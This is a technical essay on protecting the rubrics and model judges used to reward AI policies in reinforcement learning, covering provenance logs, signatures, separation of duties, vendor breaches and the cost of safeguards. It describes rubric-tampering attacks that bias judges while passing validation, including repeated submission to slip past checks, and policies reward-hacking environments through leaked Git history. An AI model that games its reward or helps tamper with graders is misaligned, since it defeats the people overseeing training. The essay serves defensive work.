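The other two promises are harder to check. In its safety framework, xAI (2026) lists role-based permissions and regular access reviews, but these general security measures don't show whether one employee can still change a prompt alone. It also lists alerts based on public comments on X, and in an earlier version of the framework, xAI (2025) says it watches Grok's public conversations and responds rapidly. In July 2025, two months after xAI promised constant monitoring, the faulty update it blamed for the antisemitic posts was live for 16 hours.

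In the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company traced the problem to an update to code upstream of the bot, which had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. Because the update didn't change the prompt itself, even a complete history of the prompt might not have revealed the cause.

### How a system prompt resembles a rubric

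A system prompt tells a model how to respond. Like a rubric, it is text that an employee can edit without changing a model's weights, and one edit can affect a very large number of responses.

A bad rubric edit is harder to notice and to undo than a bad system prompt edit. Grok's replies were public, so users noticed the change within a day, whereas usually only the developer's staff and programs have access to the responses a policy writes during training. Restoring a system prompt removes the unwanted instruction at once, but a policy keeps what it has already learned from a bad rubric, because restoring the rubric changes only future rewards.

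### What the record would contain

The most important entry is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single word in the rubric gives a completely different hash, so the team can check whether the judge read the approved version. A full record for one rubric might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What the team can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric hash | Begins 7c1e | Whether the judge used the approved text |
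| Author | An employee's account, or a model and its version | Who or what wrote the change |
| Approver | A second employee's account | Whether anyone else reviewed it |
| Reason | "Two criteria both reward cold packs" | Whether the edit does what its author said |
| Judge | Hash of the weights and of the judge's instructions | Whether the judge changed too |
| Aggregation code | Hash of the code that combines the scores | Whether the formula changed |
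| Training steps | Run 12, steps 1,446 to 3,100 | Which checkpoints the edit could have affected |

A model may well have changed the rubric, as in systems that add criteria during training. The record then needs the model's version and instructions, the name of the person who started it, and every version of the rubric it produced.

The judge entry is weaker when a vendor runs the judge, because the customer can't hash weights it doesn't have and can record only the model name it requested. The record should mark such entries as unverified. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes an inventory tool for AI systems that similarly labels each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved.

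### Signatures and append-only logs

A record is of little use if the person who changed the rubric can also change the record. Software developers have faced this problem for years, because an attacker who tampers with one widely used component can reach everyone who installs it, and they rely on two techniques to address it.

One way to protect the record of a rubric change is a digital signature. The approver signs the record's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone edits the record afterwards, the check fails.

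The second is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. In a simple version, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry would change its hash, which would no longer match the copy in the next entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so the team should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control.

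Three existing tools cover most of this. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a software provenance record should contain. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the main fields, including the identity of the system that built the software, its instructions and settings, and hashes of the components it used. SLSA stores these claims in a format from in-toto, a framework for recording each step of the process. Sigstore handles signing by creating a short-lived key tied to the signer's login, so nobody has to guard a permanent key. It then enters the signature in a log called Rekor.

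A training step fits this format quite well. The training program takes the place of the system that builds the software. The inputs are the previous policy, the prompts, the rubrics, the judge and the aggregation code, and the output is the updated policy.

Researchers have started to adapt these tools to machine learning. According to *Sentry* (2025), Google's Model Transparency project does this with Sigstore and SLSA, and a framework called *Atlas* (2025) records the steps of a machine-learning pipeline. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) is closer to grading, because each of its signed records ties a measurement to hashes of its inputs and of the rules in force. No published system appears to do this for rubrics or the rewards calculated from them. A rubric is a small text file that existing tools can sign, so the obstacle probably isn't technical.

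In the Grok incident, someone bypassed the review process, so a log kept by that process would have had no entry for the change. This suggests making the record in the training program instead. The program should calculate the hash whenever it loads a rubric and stop if it can't find a matching approval. This would also avoid the gaps that come from updating a public copy by hand.

Someone who controls the training program could still make it log one rubric and send another to the judge. If different people run the judge, they can keep a separate log of the text it receives, and a program can compare the two logs.

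### Finding the affected checkpoints

Suppose a training run completes 100 steps a day and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the policy, every 200 steps. On day 10, after step 1,000, someone edits a template for medical rubrics so that it rewards recommending a certain brand of bandage. Three weeks later, after step 3,100, a reviewer notices that the policy keeps recommending that brand.

The log shows that the run was still working through science prompts on day 10 and first used the edited template at step 1,446. The last unaffected checkpoint is therefore the one from step 1,400. The team discards the eight later checkpoints, restores the template, and resumes training from there. With less information, it would have to repeat more of the run:

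| What the team knows | Last checkpoint it can trust | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the template is wrong now | None | 3,100 |
| The date of the edit | Step 1,000 | 2,100 |
| Which steps used the edited template | Step 1,400 | 1,700 |

Restoring the template and continuing from step 3,100 does little to remove the habit of naming the brand if the original rubric has no criterion about brands. Two responses that differ only in whether they include the brand name then get the same score, and therefore the same advantage.

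The team could save more work by regrading stored responses under both versions of the template. If the edit changed the advantages of only a few responses, the team might be able to keep a later checkpoint. This would be risky, because a habit too rare to notice can still spread later, as the planted habit did in Lai and colleagues' experiments.

The damage may also have spread to other projects. A colleague might have started another model from the step 2,000 checkpoint or used its answers as training data. The team can find these projects only if the people running them recorded which checkpoint they used.

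This works only if the record lists everything that affected the reward. If it included each prompt's rubric but left out the shared template, the search would miss the edit. Ordinary software builds can have the same problem. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* cites a study that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects. It also cites a tool that avoids such errors by tracing what a build uses rather than relying on a declared list. A training program could likewise log every file it opens while calculating a reward.

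### What *AI Integrity* proposes

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from secret or unauthorised changes, contains the fullest set of proposals. It focuses on training data and model weights, but much of it applies to rubrics and judges.

For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend limiting who can make changes, requiring more than one person to authorise each change, and using storage that nobody can overwrite. The developer would keep copies in several places and periodically recalculate their hashes. It would also log every filter or edit applied to the data and record which model generated each synthetic example. They want extra scrutiny for data from outside suppliers, but say more research is needed on how a supplier could prove its data is sound, a problem that also applies to teams that buy rubrics.

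The component they discuss that is most like a judge is the program that filters training data, since both influence what the model learns. An attacker could replace the filter with a less accurate one or tamper with its development. They propose requiring joint authorisation for every update, keeping a tamper-proof log of all changes, and regularly testing the filter with planted bad examples that it should catch.

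For model weights, they suggest checking regularly that the hash of the model in use matches that of the approved model. They note that this is much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and no fixed hash exists. A judge usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so a team that runs its own judge can use this check on it throughout, but the policy needs a different kind of record.

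One option they describe is saving a snapshot at every step, possibly with the weights before and after the update, the data, the random seeds and other details. They expect this to create major storage problems. In the example above, if the policy had 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one copy of the weights per step would take about 43 terabytes over 3,100 steps, compared with 0.21 terabytes for the 15 ordinary checkpoints. A list of the rubric hashes used at each step would add only a few kilobytes per step and let a team trace a bad edit without saving full snapshots.

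Banerjee and Aarne call the field "significantly underdeveloped". They warn that many of these measures slow developers down enough to discourage adoption, and they doubt that market incentives alone will get the missing research funded. They want the US standards agency, NIST, to write voluntary security standards, starting with protection against insiders and criminal groups. Defences against the most capable governments would come later because some of the technology doesn't exist yet. Those first standards would already be useful for rubrics, since the main worry is often an employee with editing rights.

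### An approved rubric can still be bad

A record proves who approved a rubric, but it doesn't prove that the rubric is sound. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* makes the same point about software, noting that a signed record can establish how a program was built without proving that it is safe.

Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that, days before Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI had updated its published instructions, telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Anyone could read the change, but publishing it didn't prevent the posts. The change may not have been their main cause, given the faulty code.

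Rubrics can fail this way without an attacker. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by models on questions that the available evidence can't answer. Another model writes a response designed to score well, and a judge applies the rubric literally to that response and an honest one. In one case, the response built on a faulty inference scored 100 out of 100 and the honest one scored 36. A provenance record for that rubric could be complete and correctly signed. So could a record of the edits by Ding and colleagues, which human raters tended to prefer to the originals.

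The record is also only as trustworthy as the approver. A signature made with a stolen login looks the same as one made by the login's owner, and two employees who conspire can approve each other's edits. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. A log that executives can't erase would preserve evidence of any override, but someone else would need the authority to act on it.

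## Separating rubric authors from judge operators

Having a second person approve a rubric adds little protection if the author and the approver work for the same company and want to make the same sale. This can easily happen when a laboratory buys training tasks, because the seller often supplies both the task and the means of grading it.

### How laboratories buy training tasks

In early 2026, Barber and Denain described this market in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, drawing on calls and written answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that supply them. A task is a prompt plus a grader, which may be an automatic test or a model judge with a rubric. The policy attempts the task inside an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a shopping website. Vendors often build and sell tasks and environments together. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and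 RL for Science* counts more than 35 new companies selling environments. Older suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too.

Laboratories pay vendors partly for quality control. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck". Finding experts is easier than managing them, and one researcher wondered how anyone can be sure that contractors aren't just using language models. A single supplier may therefore write the criteria, test them and vouch for them. If one of its employees plants a criterion, their colleagues may be the only people who check it.

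Vendors can sell a task to one laboratory or to several. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much, so laboratories have a strong incentive to share. An altered rubric in a shared task could affect every laboratory that trains on it. Customers could warn one another about faults, but they are competitors, and some keep their training priorities secret. Anyone who can buy a shared task can also read its rubric, and *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that American data vendors also sell to Chinese laboratories. A laboratory therefore shouldn't rely on shared tasks for its held-out tests.

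Vendors often know little about how customers use their products. One founder said it would be hard to tell how much customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning versus producing example solutions. This is good for security, because a vendor's employee who alters a rubric can't be sure when, or whether, a laboratory will train on it.

According to seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, some buyers already keep their own environments, including rubrics and reward functions, and ask vendors only for reasoning data to fit them. Barber and Denain also found laboratories doing more of this work themselves, partly to keep their plans confidential. Working in-house removes the vendor's access, but it doesn't separate duties if the same employee writes the rubrics and runs the judge.

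### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a security breach to Fortune in April 2026. A hacking group had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials and was there for only a few hours, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records.

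In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, Mercor told its experts that it had finished its investigation and that the incident had affected their personal information. Reports that the intruders also took customers' datasets and project details were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and The Next Web (2026) suggested that the risk to Meta's training methods outweighed the drawbacks of stopping.

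None of these reports describes an altered rubric. But a theft can make one easier to carry out, since stolen files may show which criteria a laboratory uses and stolen credentials may let someone edit them. If the vendor also stores the examples that the laboratory uses to check those rubrics, one breach can expose both, so the laboratory should keep the examples somewhere else.

### Three roles for one grader

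Security specialists call the general remedy separation of duties. NIST defines it in control AC-5 of Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security measures. Under AC-5, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation must identify and document the duties it needs to separate, then set access rights to match. The aim is to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", meaning harm that one dishonest person could do alone. One example in AC-5 is that staff who manage access rights shouldn't also manage the audit records.

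The fuller discussion in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* adds that separation-of-duties violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to consider all of them together. For example, an engineer might be able to edit both the rubric store and the judge's configuration. Each permission looks reasonable to the person who manages that system, but together they give the engineer control of the whole grade.

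NIST wrote AC-5 for information systems in general, but a team could apply it to a grader by dividing the work among three parties. In the table, "validation data" means the human-labelled examples the team uses to decide whether to accept a rubric or judge, and "task mix" means the subjects in the training run and their proportions.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Must not see |
|---|---|---|---|
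| Rubric author | The subject, practice prompts and sample responses | Drafts of the rubric | The validation data, the task mix and, ideally, the judge |
| Judge operator | Approved rubrics and the responses to grade | The judge, its version and its instructions | The validation labels, or which requests are tests |
| Validator | The validation data, the task mix, all drafts and the judge's verdicts | Nothing, but can reject a rubric or a judge | No restriction, which is why it has no editing rights |

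The judge operator must not be able to recognise the validator's test requests, or an altered judge could grade only those correctly. The validator can avoid this by running its own copy of the judge, but this wouldn't show whether training uses a different one. It can also mix test responses in with ordinary grading requests. The operator then sees the test responses, though not their labels, so the validator has to keep replacing the responses. If an outside company hosts the judge, the validator can only use the mixed-in tests.

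Someone other than the judge operator also needs to own the code that combines the scores. The training team could own it, and the validator could recalculate a sample of rewards.

### What to hide from a rubric author

Hiding the judge from a rubric's author prevents the author from testing edits on it, but the author can still test them on another model. Ding and colleagues tuned rubrics against one judge, and those rubrics also made two other judges less accurate, though the drop was usually smaller.

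The attack depended more on having examples to test against. The search used a small labelled sample from the benchmark to discard edits that would fail the check, and another from the target task to find edits that did damage. An author without the benchmark sample can't tell whether an edit will pass, and one without the target sample can't measure the harm.

The samples in this experiment came from public collections, including UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena, so a laboratory that validates its rubrics on a public benchmark has not hidden the examples and needs to collect its own. The task mix is harder to conceal because someone who writes medical criteria knows that the subject is medicine. The laboratory can still withhold the training prompts, the share of training devoted to medicine, and the other subjects that will reuse a generic criterion.

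Ding and colleagues came closest to testing hidden validation data when they added a second benchmark as a defence, because the search hadn't used it. This benchmark seems to have ruled out the original edit on three of the four target tasks, but not the most damaging one. Hidden data can thus block some edits completely, whereas hiding the judge at best weakened them. However, the hidden examples must cover the subject the attacker has chosen.

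Repeated attempts also weaken this protection. Suppose the validator has 500 labelled pairs and accepts a new rubric if the judge gets at least 390 of them right, or 78%. A sound rubric with a true accuracy of 80% would pass about 88% of the time. An altered one with a true accuracy of 75% would pass by luck about 7% of the time. If the author could submit 20 such altered versions, and their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about three in four.

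The validator should therefore limit the number of drafts, keep the rejected ones, and retest any successful draft on fresh pairs. An altered rubric that passed by luck would have only a 7% chance of passing again. The validator should also avoid explaining rejections in detail, since a list of the failed examples would give the author the data the validator is supposed to hide.

### Honest authors need feedback

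This secrecy has a drawback, because criteria are rarely right on the first draft. A founder told Barber and Denain that checking a task against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Authors also have to set the right difficulty. If every attempt gets the same score, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from the task, and several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Authors have to let a model try the task to measure that rate.

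*How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, draws on experience of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. It reports that laboratories already complain that vendors lack subject experts and don't read trajectories, the step-by-step records of a model's attempts. Rubric authors would do worse work if separating the roles kept all trajectories from them.

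A team can instead separate practice from validation. The author gets practice prompts, trajectories from an earlier version of the policy, and verdicts from a substitute judge. If harmful edits carry over from one judge to another, improvements probably do too, so the substitute should be good enough for most drafting. The author can revise on this material as often as necessary, and the validator uses the hidden examples only for the final decision.

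The practice material also needs protection. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the model that reworded the rubrics was instructed to improve them by correcting the judge's mistakes, and it wasn't told that it was part of an attack. The mistakes on the benchmark were real, but the supposed mistakes on the target task were correct verdicts. A human author who trusted such feedback could make the same harmful edits in good faith.

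Whoever supplies the feedback can therefore influence a rubric without permission to edit it. The practice labels should come from people who neither write rubrics nor run judges, and the validation labels should come from yet another group. Otherwise the same false labels could lead to a bad edit and also cause it to pass validation.

### When a team is too small

A small team may struggle to staff three separate parties. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. Employees told them that laboratories assign too few people to check environments, because managers want senior researchers to work on capabilities and consider delays too damaging. They also report that two thirds of the environments released with Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 leaked information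 through their Git logs, the stored history of code changes. A policy can sometimes cheat by finding a later version of the code where someone has already fixed the problem.

With only two people, it is better for one to write rubrics and run the judge while the other holds the validation data. This gives up the secrecy of the judge, which is the least valuable protection. Giving one person both the judge and the validation data would be riskier, because that person could alter the judge and then approve it. NIST doesn't expect every system to have this control. STIG Viewer lists AC-5 for systems where a failure would have a moderate or high impact, so a small experiment that nobody will deploy could reasonably go without it.

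Laboratories could also use outside checkers. CMLKevin and Sun plan to place staff inside laboratories to find and fix broken environments. These staff would have no stake in the original work, but someone else should approve their fixes, since a person who repairs a grader can also damage it. Outside firms also create a shared risk when many laboratories use them. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes incidents at three competing developers that reportedly involved the same testing company. If all three also used one firm as their validator, a single intruder there could learn the hidden examples of all three.

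### Collusion and shared intruders

The protection in AC-5 applies only "without collusion". A rubric author and a validator who work together can approve almost anything. But a dishonest author still has to recruit a validator, who may refuse or report the attempt. Choosing the validator at random for each draft makes collusion harder. If one of ten possible validators is corrupt, a draft has a 10% chance of reaching that person. Requiring approval from two validators prevents the corrupt one from approving a draft alone.

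One supplier can also buy another. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, an AI-training startup that Mercor's chief executive had backed, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). A laboratory that bought rubrics from one and validation data from the other would then have had a single supplier for both. The laboratory's contracts should require notice of a sale, so that it can move the validation work before the new owner gets access.

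An intruder could compromise both the rubric author and the judge operator, without help from either, by attacking software they both use. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers again distributed a malicious version of LiteLLM in October 2026. It was available for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. A vendor that writes rubrics and a laboratory that runs judges could both plausibly use LiteLLM. If they did, one attack could give an intruder credentials from each.

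The rubric author and the judge operator may share a weak point further up their supply chains than either realises. Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches that same month. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the second began at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The intruders took datasets and billing information. Two parties that have never dealt with each other could both lose data this way if they use the same host, or if their hosts use the same provider.

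Keeping every party's software completely separate would be expensive, but the validator is the easiest to isolate. It needs only the labelled examples, a copy of the judge and a record of the judge's decisions, which can all sit on a machine with few outside libraries and its own login system. If an outside company hosts the judge, the validator has to connect to that service, but it can use a separate account and its own simpler software. An intruder who compromised both the author and the operator could still change the rubric and the judge. The validator would have a good chance of noticing if it kept testing the grader used in training, not just the version it approved before the run.

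## What each design costs on one training run

Some protections add judge fees and others take people's time, so this section compares all five by pricing them on the same run. Suppose a team trains for 600 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, which makes 307,200 responses to grade. Each grading takes 3,000 input tokens (instructions, prompt, rubric and response) and 500 output tokens. The totals below are original estimates based on list prices and stated assumptions.

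### Judge fees

Over the run, one judge reads 921.6 million tokens and writes 153.6 million. Yang and colleagues quote $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for their training judge, and $3 and $15 for their stronger reference judge. The training judge would cost 921.6 × 0.15 + 153.6 × 0.60 ≈ $230.

The table adds current prices from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud.

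| Judge or panel | Dollars per million tokens, input / output | Cost of grading every response |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.15 / 0.60 | $230 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 / 15 | $5,070 |
| Three judges at that price | 3 / 15 each | $15,200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 / 0.50 | $170 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 / 40 | $13,500 |
| Mid-priced panel: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2 / 10, 2 / 10, 1.50 / 7.50 | $9,300 |
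| Leading panel: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | 8 / 40, 8 / 40, 3 / 15 | $32,100 |

The price gap between cheap and strong judges has widened. On this run, Yang and colleagues' strong judge would cost 22 times as much as their cheap one, while Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Haiku 5.5.

A reference panel is far cheaper because it grades so few responses. If three judges grade 300 responses every 20 steps, they produce 27,000 grades in total. That costs about $450 at Yang and colleagues' price for the strong judge and $940 for today's leading panel. The scores aren't needed immediately, so the team can also use the three companies' 40% to 50% discounts for non-urgent work, which reduce the leading panel's cost to about $510.

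The 500 output tokens per grading may be too few. Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges explain every verdict, and the medical rubrics that Yang and colleagues used average about 30 criteria. Google also charges for a model's reasoning as output. At 2,000 output tokens per grading, using the leading panel to grade every response would cost $75,900.

If 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens are the same for all 16 responses to a prompt, and this shared text comes before the response, caching would cut Fable 5.2's bill from $13,500 to about $9,100. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store the shared text and $0.20 per million to reread it, instead of $8 per million each time.

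Fees grow in proportion to the number of responses. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs went through 12,519 prompts five times and produced about a million responses. Grading them with the leading panel would cost $105,000. A run 100 times the size of the example would cost $16,900 with Haiku and $3.2 million with the leading panel. The reference panel would still cost $940 if the team kept to 30 checkpoints.

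A larger policy costs more to train but doesn't raise judge fees, so the same panel takes a smaller share of the budget. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter policy on 16 H100 chips for about a day and a half, and a 32-billion-parameter one on 32 chips for about four days. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, those runs would cost about $1,700 and $9,200.

### Labels, rubrics and staff time

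Human labels cost much more than a reference panel. Mercor claims to pay its experts an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Its *Business Domain Expert* listing pays $60 to $80 an hour, and its *Expert Model Trainer* listing pays $50 to $140. The research firm Sacra puts contractors' pay at 60% to 70% of Mercor's revenue, which implies that customers pay an average of about $123 to $143 an hour.

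If a label takes ten minutes, 3,000 labels take 500 hours, for which the experts earn $43,000 and the customer pays $61,000 to $72,000. Raters without specialist knowledge are cheaper. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers of all kinds. Many of them could spot a brand name in medical advice, but not a wrong dose.

Labelling single criteria is faster because a rater can mark all of a response's criteria after reading it once. Mahmoud and colleagues collected roughly 3,200 expert labels per subject from only 100 prompts. But a rater who misreads a response may get several of its criteria wrong, so these labels provide less information than 3,200 independent checks would.

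The cost of a second set of rubrics depends on who writes it. If a model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,500 for each of 19,200 prompts, the set costs about $550 with Gemini 4 Neon or $1,460 with Fable 5.2. If experts write it and take an hour per rubric, it costs more than $2 million, so experts are affordable only for a held-out set. Rotation and dropout add no judge fees.

The remaining costs are staff time. The table assumes $150 an hour for employees and uses the customer's price for outside experts.

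| Item | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random spot check of 300 responses | 50 hours | $6,100–7,200 |
| Spot check of 3,000 responses | 500 hours | $61,000–72,000 |
| Expert-written held-out rubrics for 300 prompts | 300 hours | $37,000–43,000 |
| Building a provenance log | 80 hours, once | $12,000 |
| Second person's approval of 50 rubric changes | 25 hours | $3,750 |
| Separate validator for rubrics and judges | 40 hours | $6,000 |

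Monitoring the judge with anchors, items whose correct answers are known, adds little cost once the anchors are labeled. Labeling the 200 anchors that Li used to detect a changed judge would cost $4,100 to $4,800. Regrading one anchor for every five responses adds 61,440 gradings, which cost $34 with Haiku.

### Compared with the price of a task

These sums are small compared with the cost of commercial training tasks. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task and cite an estimate by the startup Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. They suggest that cheap, poor tasks could waste that computing. The same reasoning supports spending money on checking the grader.

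An hour of review by a second expert would add $123 to $143 to the cost of each task, or 5% to 6% of its computing cost. That is much less than the premium for exclusive tasks, which would keep rubrics private.

Judge fees are higher for such tasks because the policy may take many steps on each attempt. Suppose a judge reads 60,000 tokens per attempt and the policy makes 160 attempts at each task. The leading panel would then cost $190 per task and the mid-priced panel $55, or about 8% and 2% of the computing cost.

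### Delay and lost credit

The training program has to wait for its rewards. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, so a 500-token verdict takes about 9.5 seconds. Over 600 steps, the waiting adds up to 1.6 hours, even if the judge grades all 512 responses in a step at once. With a panel, each step has to wait for the slowest judge.

Scaled down from Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the example would take 16 chips about 11 hours and cost about $530. Leaving the chips idle for another 1.6 hours would cost less than $100. Anthropic's fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price, but using it would add $13,500 to Fable's bill to save about an hour. The delay matters more when thousands of chips are idle.

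Strict panels also deny credit to good responses. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge on their reference panel with the other two. On medical criteria, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 1.3% that the others accepted, GPT-5.4 rejected 3.5% and Gemini 3 Pro rejected 0.9%. If each judge had a veto, responses could lose credit on about 5.7% of all criteria despite two of the three judges accepting them. A policy that meets a third of its criteria could therefore lose roughly one credit in six.

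If the team skips 20% of prompts because the panel's scores barely differ on them, it needs 25% more responses to make the same number of updates, which adds about $2,300 to the mid-priced panel's bill.

### Confidentiality and terms of service

Every outside judge receives the prompts, the rubrics and the policy's responses, so a panel from three companies shares this material with three companies that may compete with the team. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge 10% more for processing in a chosen region, which adds $3,200 for the leading panel. This controls where the data is processed, but the companies still receive it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists "no data retention" among the Opus model's features, which limits how long a copy exists.

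Running an open-weight judge locally avoids the disclosure. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, but it may still be affordable. Eight extra chips would cost about $260 for 11 hours, if they could keep up with the example run.

Terms of service can rule out some judges. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have long restricted the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models, and using a judge's verdicts to set training rewards arguably counts. Some research teams still train with commercial judges, and Yang and colleagues say they used all of theirs within the terms. A company building a rival product should get written permission first, or use the commercial models only for evaluation if their terms allow that.

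Automatic enforcement could also change which models are on a panel during a run. According to Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, a request to Claude Fable 5 was sent to Claude Opus 4.8 instead if a classifier flagged it as distillation, meaning the use of one model's outputs to train another. Other classifiers redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so rubrics on these subjects might also trigger a switch. Anthropic notified users of each switch, and a team should record these notices with the verdict.

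### What to buy first

No experiment has compared these protections at equal cost, so the order here is a judgement that depends mainly on the cost of repeating the run. Repeating the example run costs about $700 in chips and cheap judging, while grading it with the mid-priced panel costs $9,300. For a run this small, detecting a fault and starting again is cheaper than paying for a panel to prevent it.

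**With about $5,000**, a small team should start with the leading reference panel, which costs $510 at the discounted price and is the cheapest independent check on the training judge. For about $60 more, the panel can compare the first and last checkpoints without seeing the rubric, which may reveal a fault in the rubric. A day of staff time ($1,200) is enough to record rubric hashes in an existing version-control system and require a second person's approval. The rest pays for about 150 human labels, because only people can catch errors that all the judges share. Someone who doesn't run the judge should hold those labels.

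A reward panel of three small models (Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna at OpenAI's discounted Flex rate, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) would also fit this budget, costing about $710 in total. The panel is further down the list because small judges are easier to exploit, but a team worried mainly about tampering by one judge's developer could reasonably buy it sooner.

With a budget of **about $50,000**, the next purchases are the full provenance log, the approvals and a separate validator, for about $22,000, followed by 100 expert-written held-out rubrics and 500 labels. The total, including the reference panel, is $45,000 to $49,000. Most of the money goes on people because an altered rubric can mislead every judge on a panel. The mid-priced reward panel is still a poor buy here, since the same $9,300 would pay for about 400 more labels. The log is a one-off expense, which frees $12,000 on later runs.

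**A budget of about $1.2 million** suits a run with 5,000 commercial tasks and, at Mechanize's estimate, $12 million of computing. Repeating even a tenth of that run would cost $1.2 million, so prevention comes first. Using the mid-priced panel as the source of rewards costs $275,000, and the team should take the median of its scores. An hour of expert review for every rubric costs $614,000 to $717,000, and the experts shouldn't work for the rubrics' supplier. That leaves enough for 3,000 labels and 1,000 hours of staff time, which would cover the log, the approvals and separate validators. If the money runs short, the team could review the shared templates first, since they affect the most tasks.
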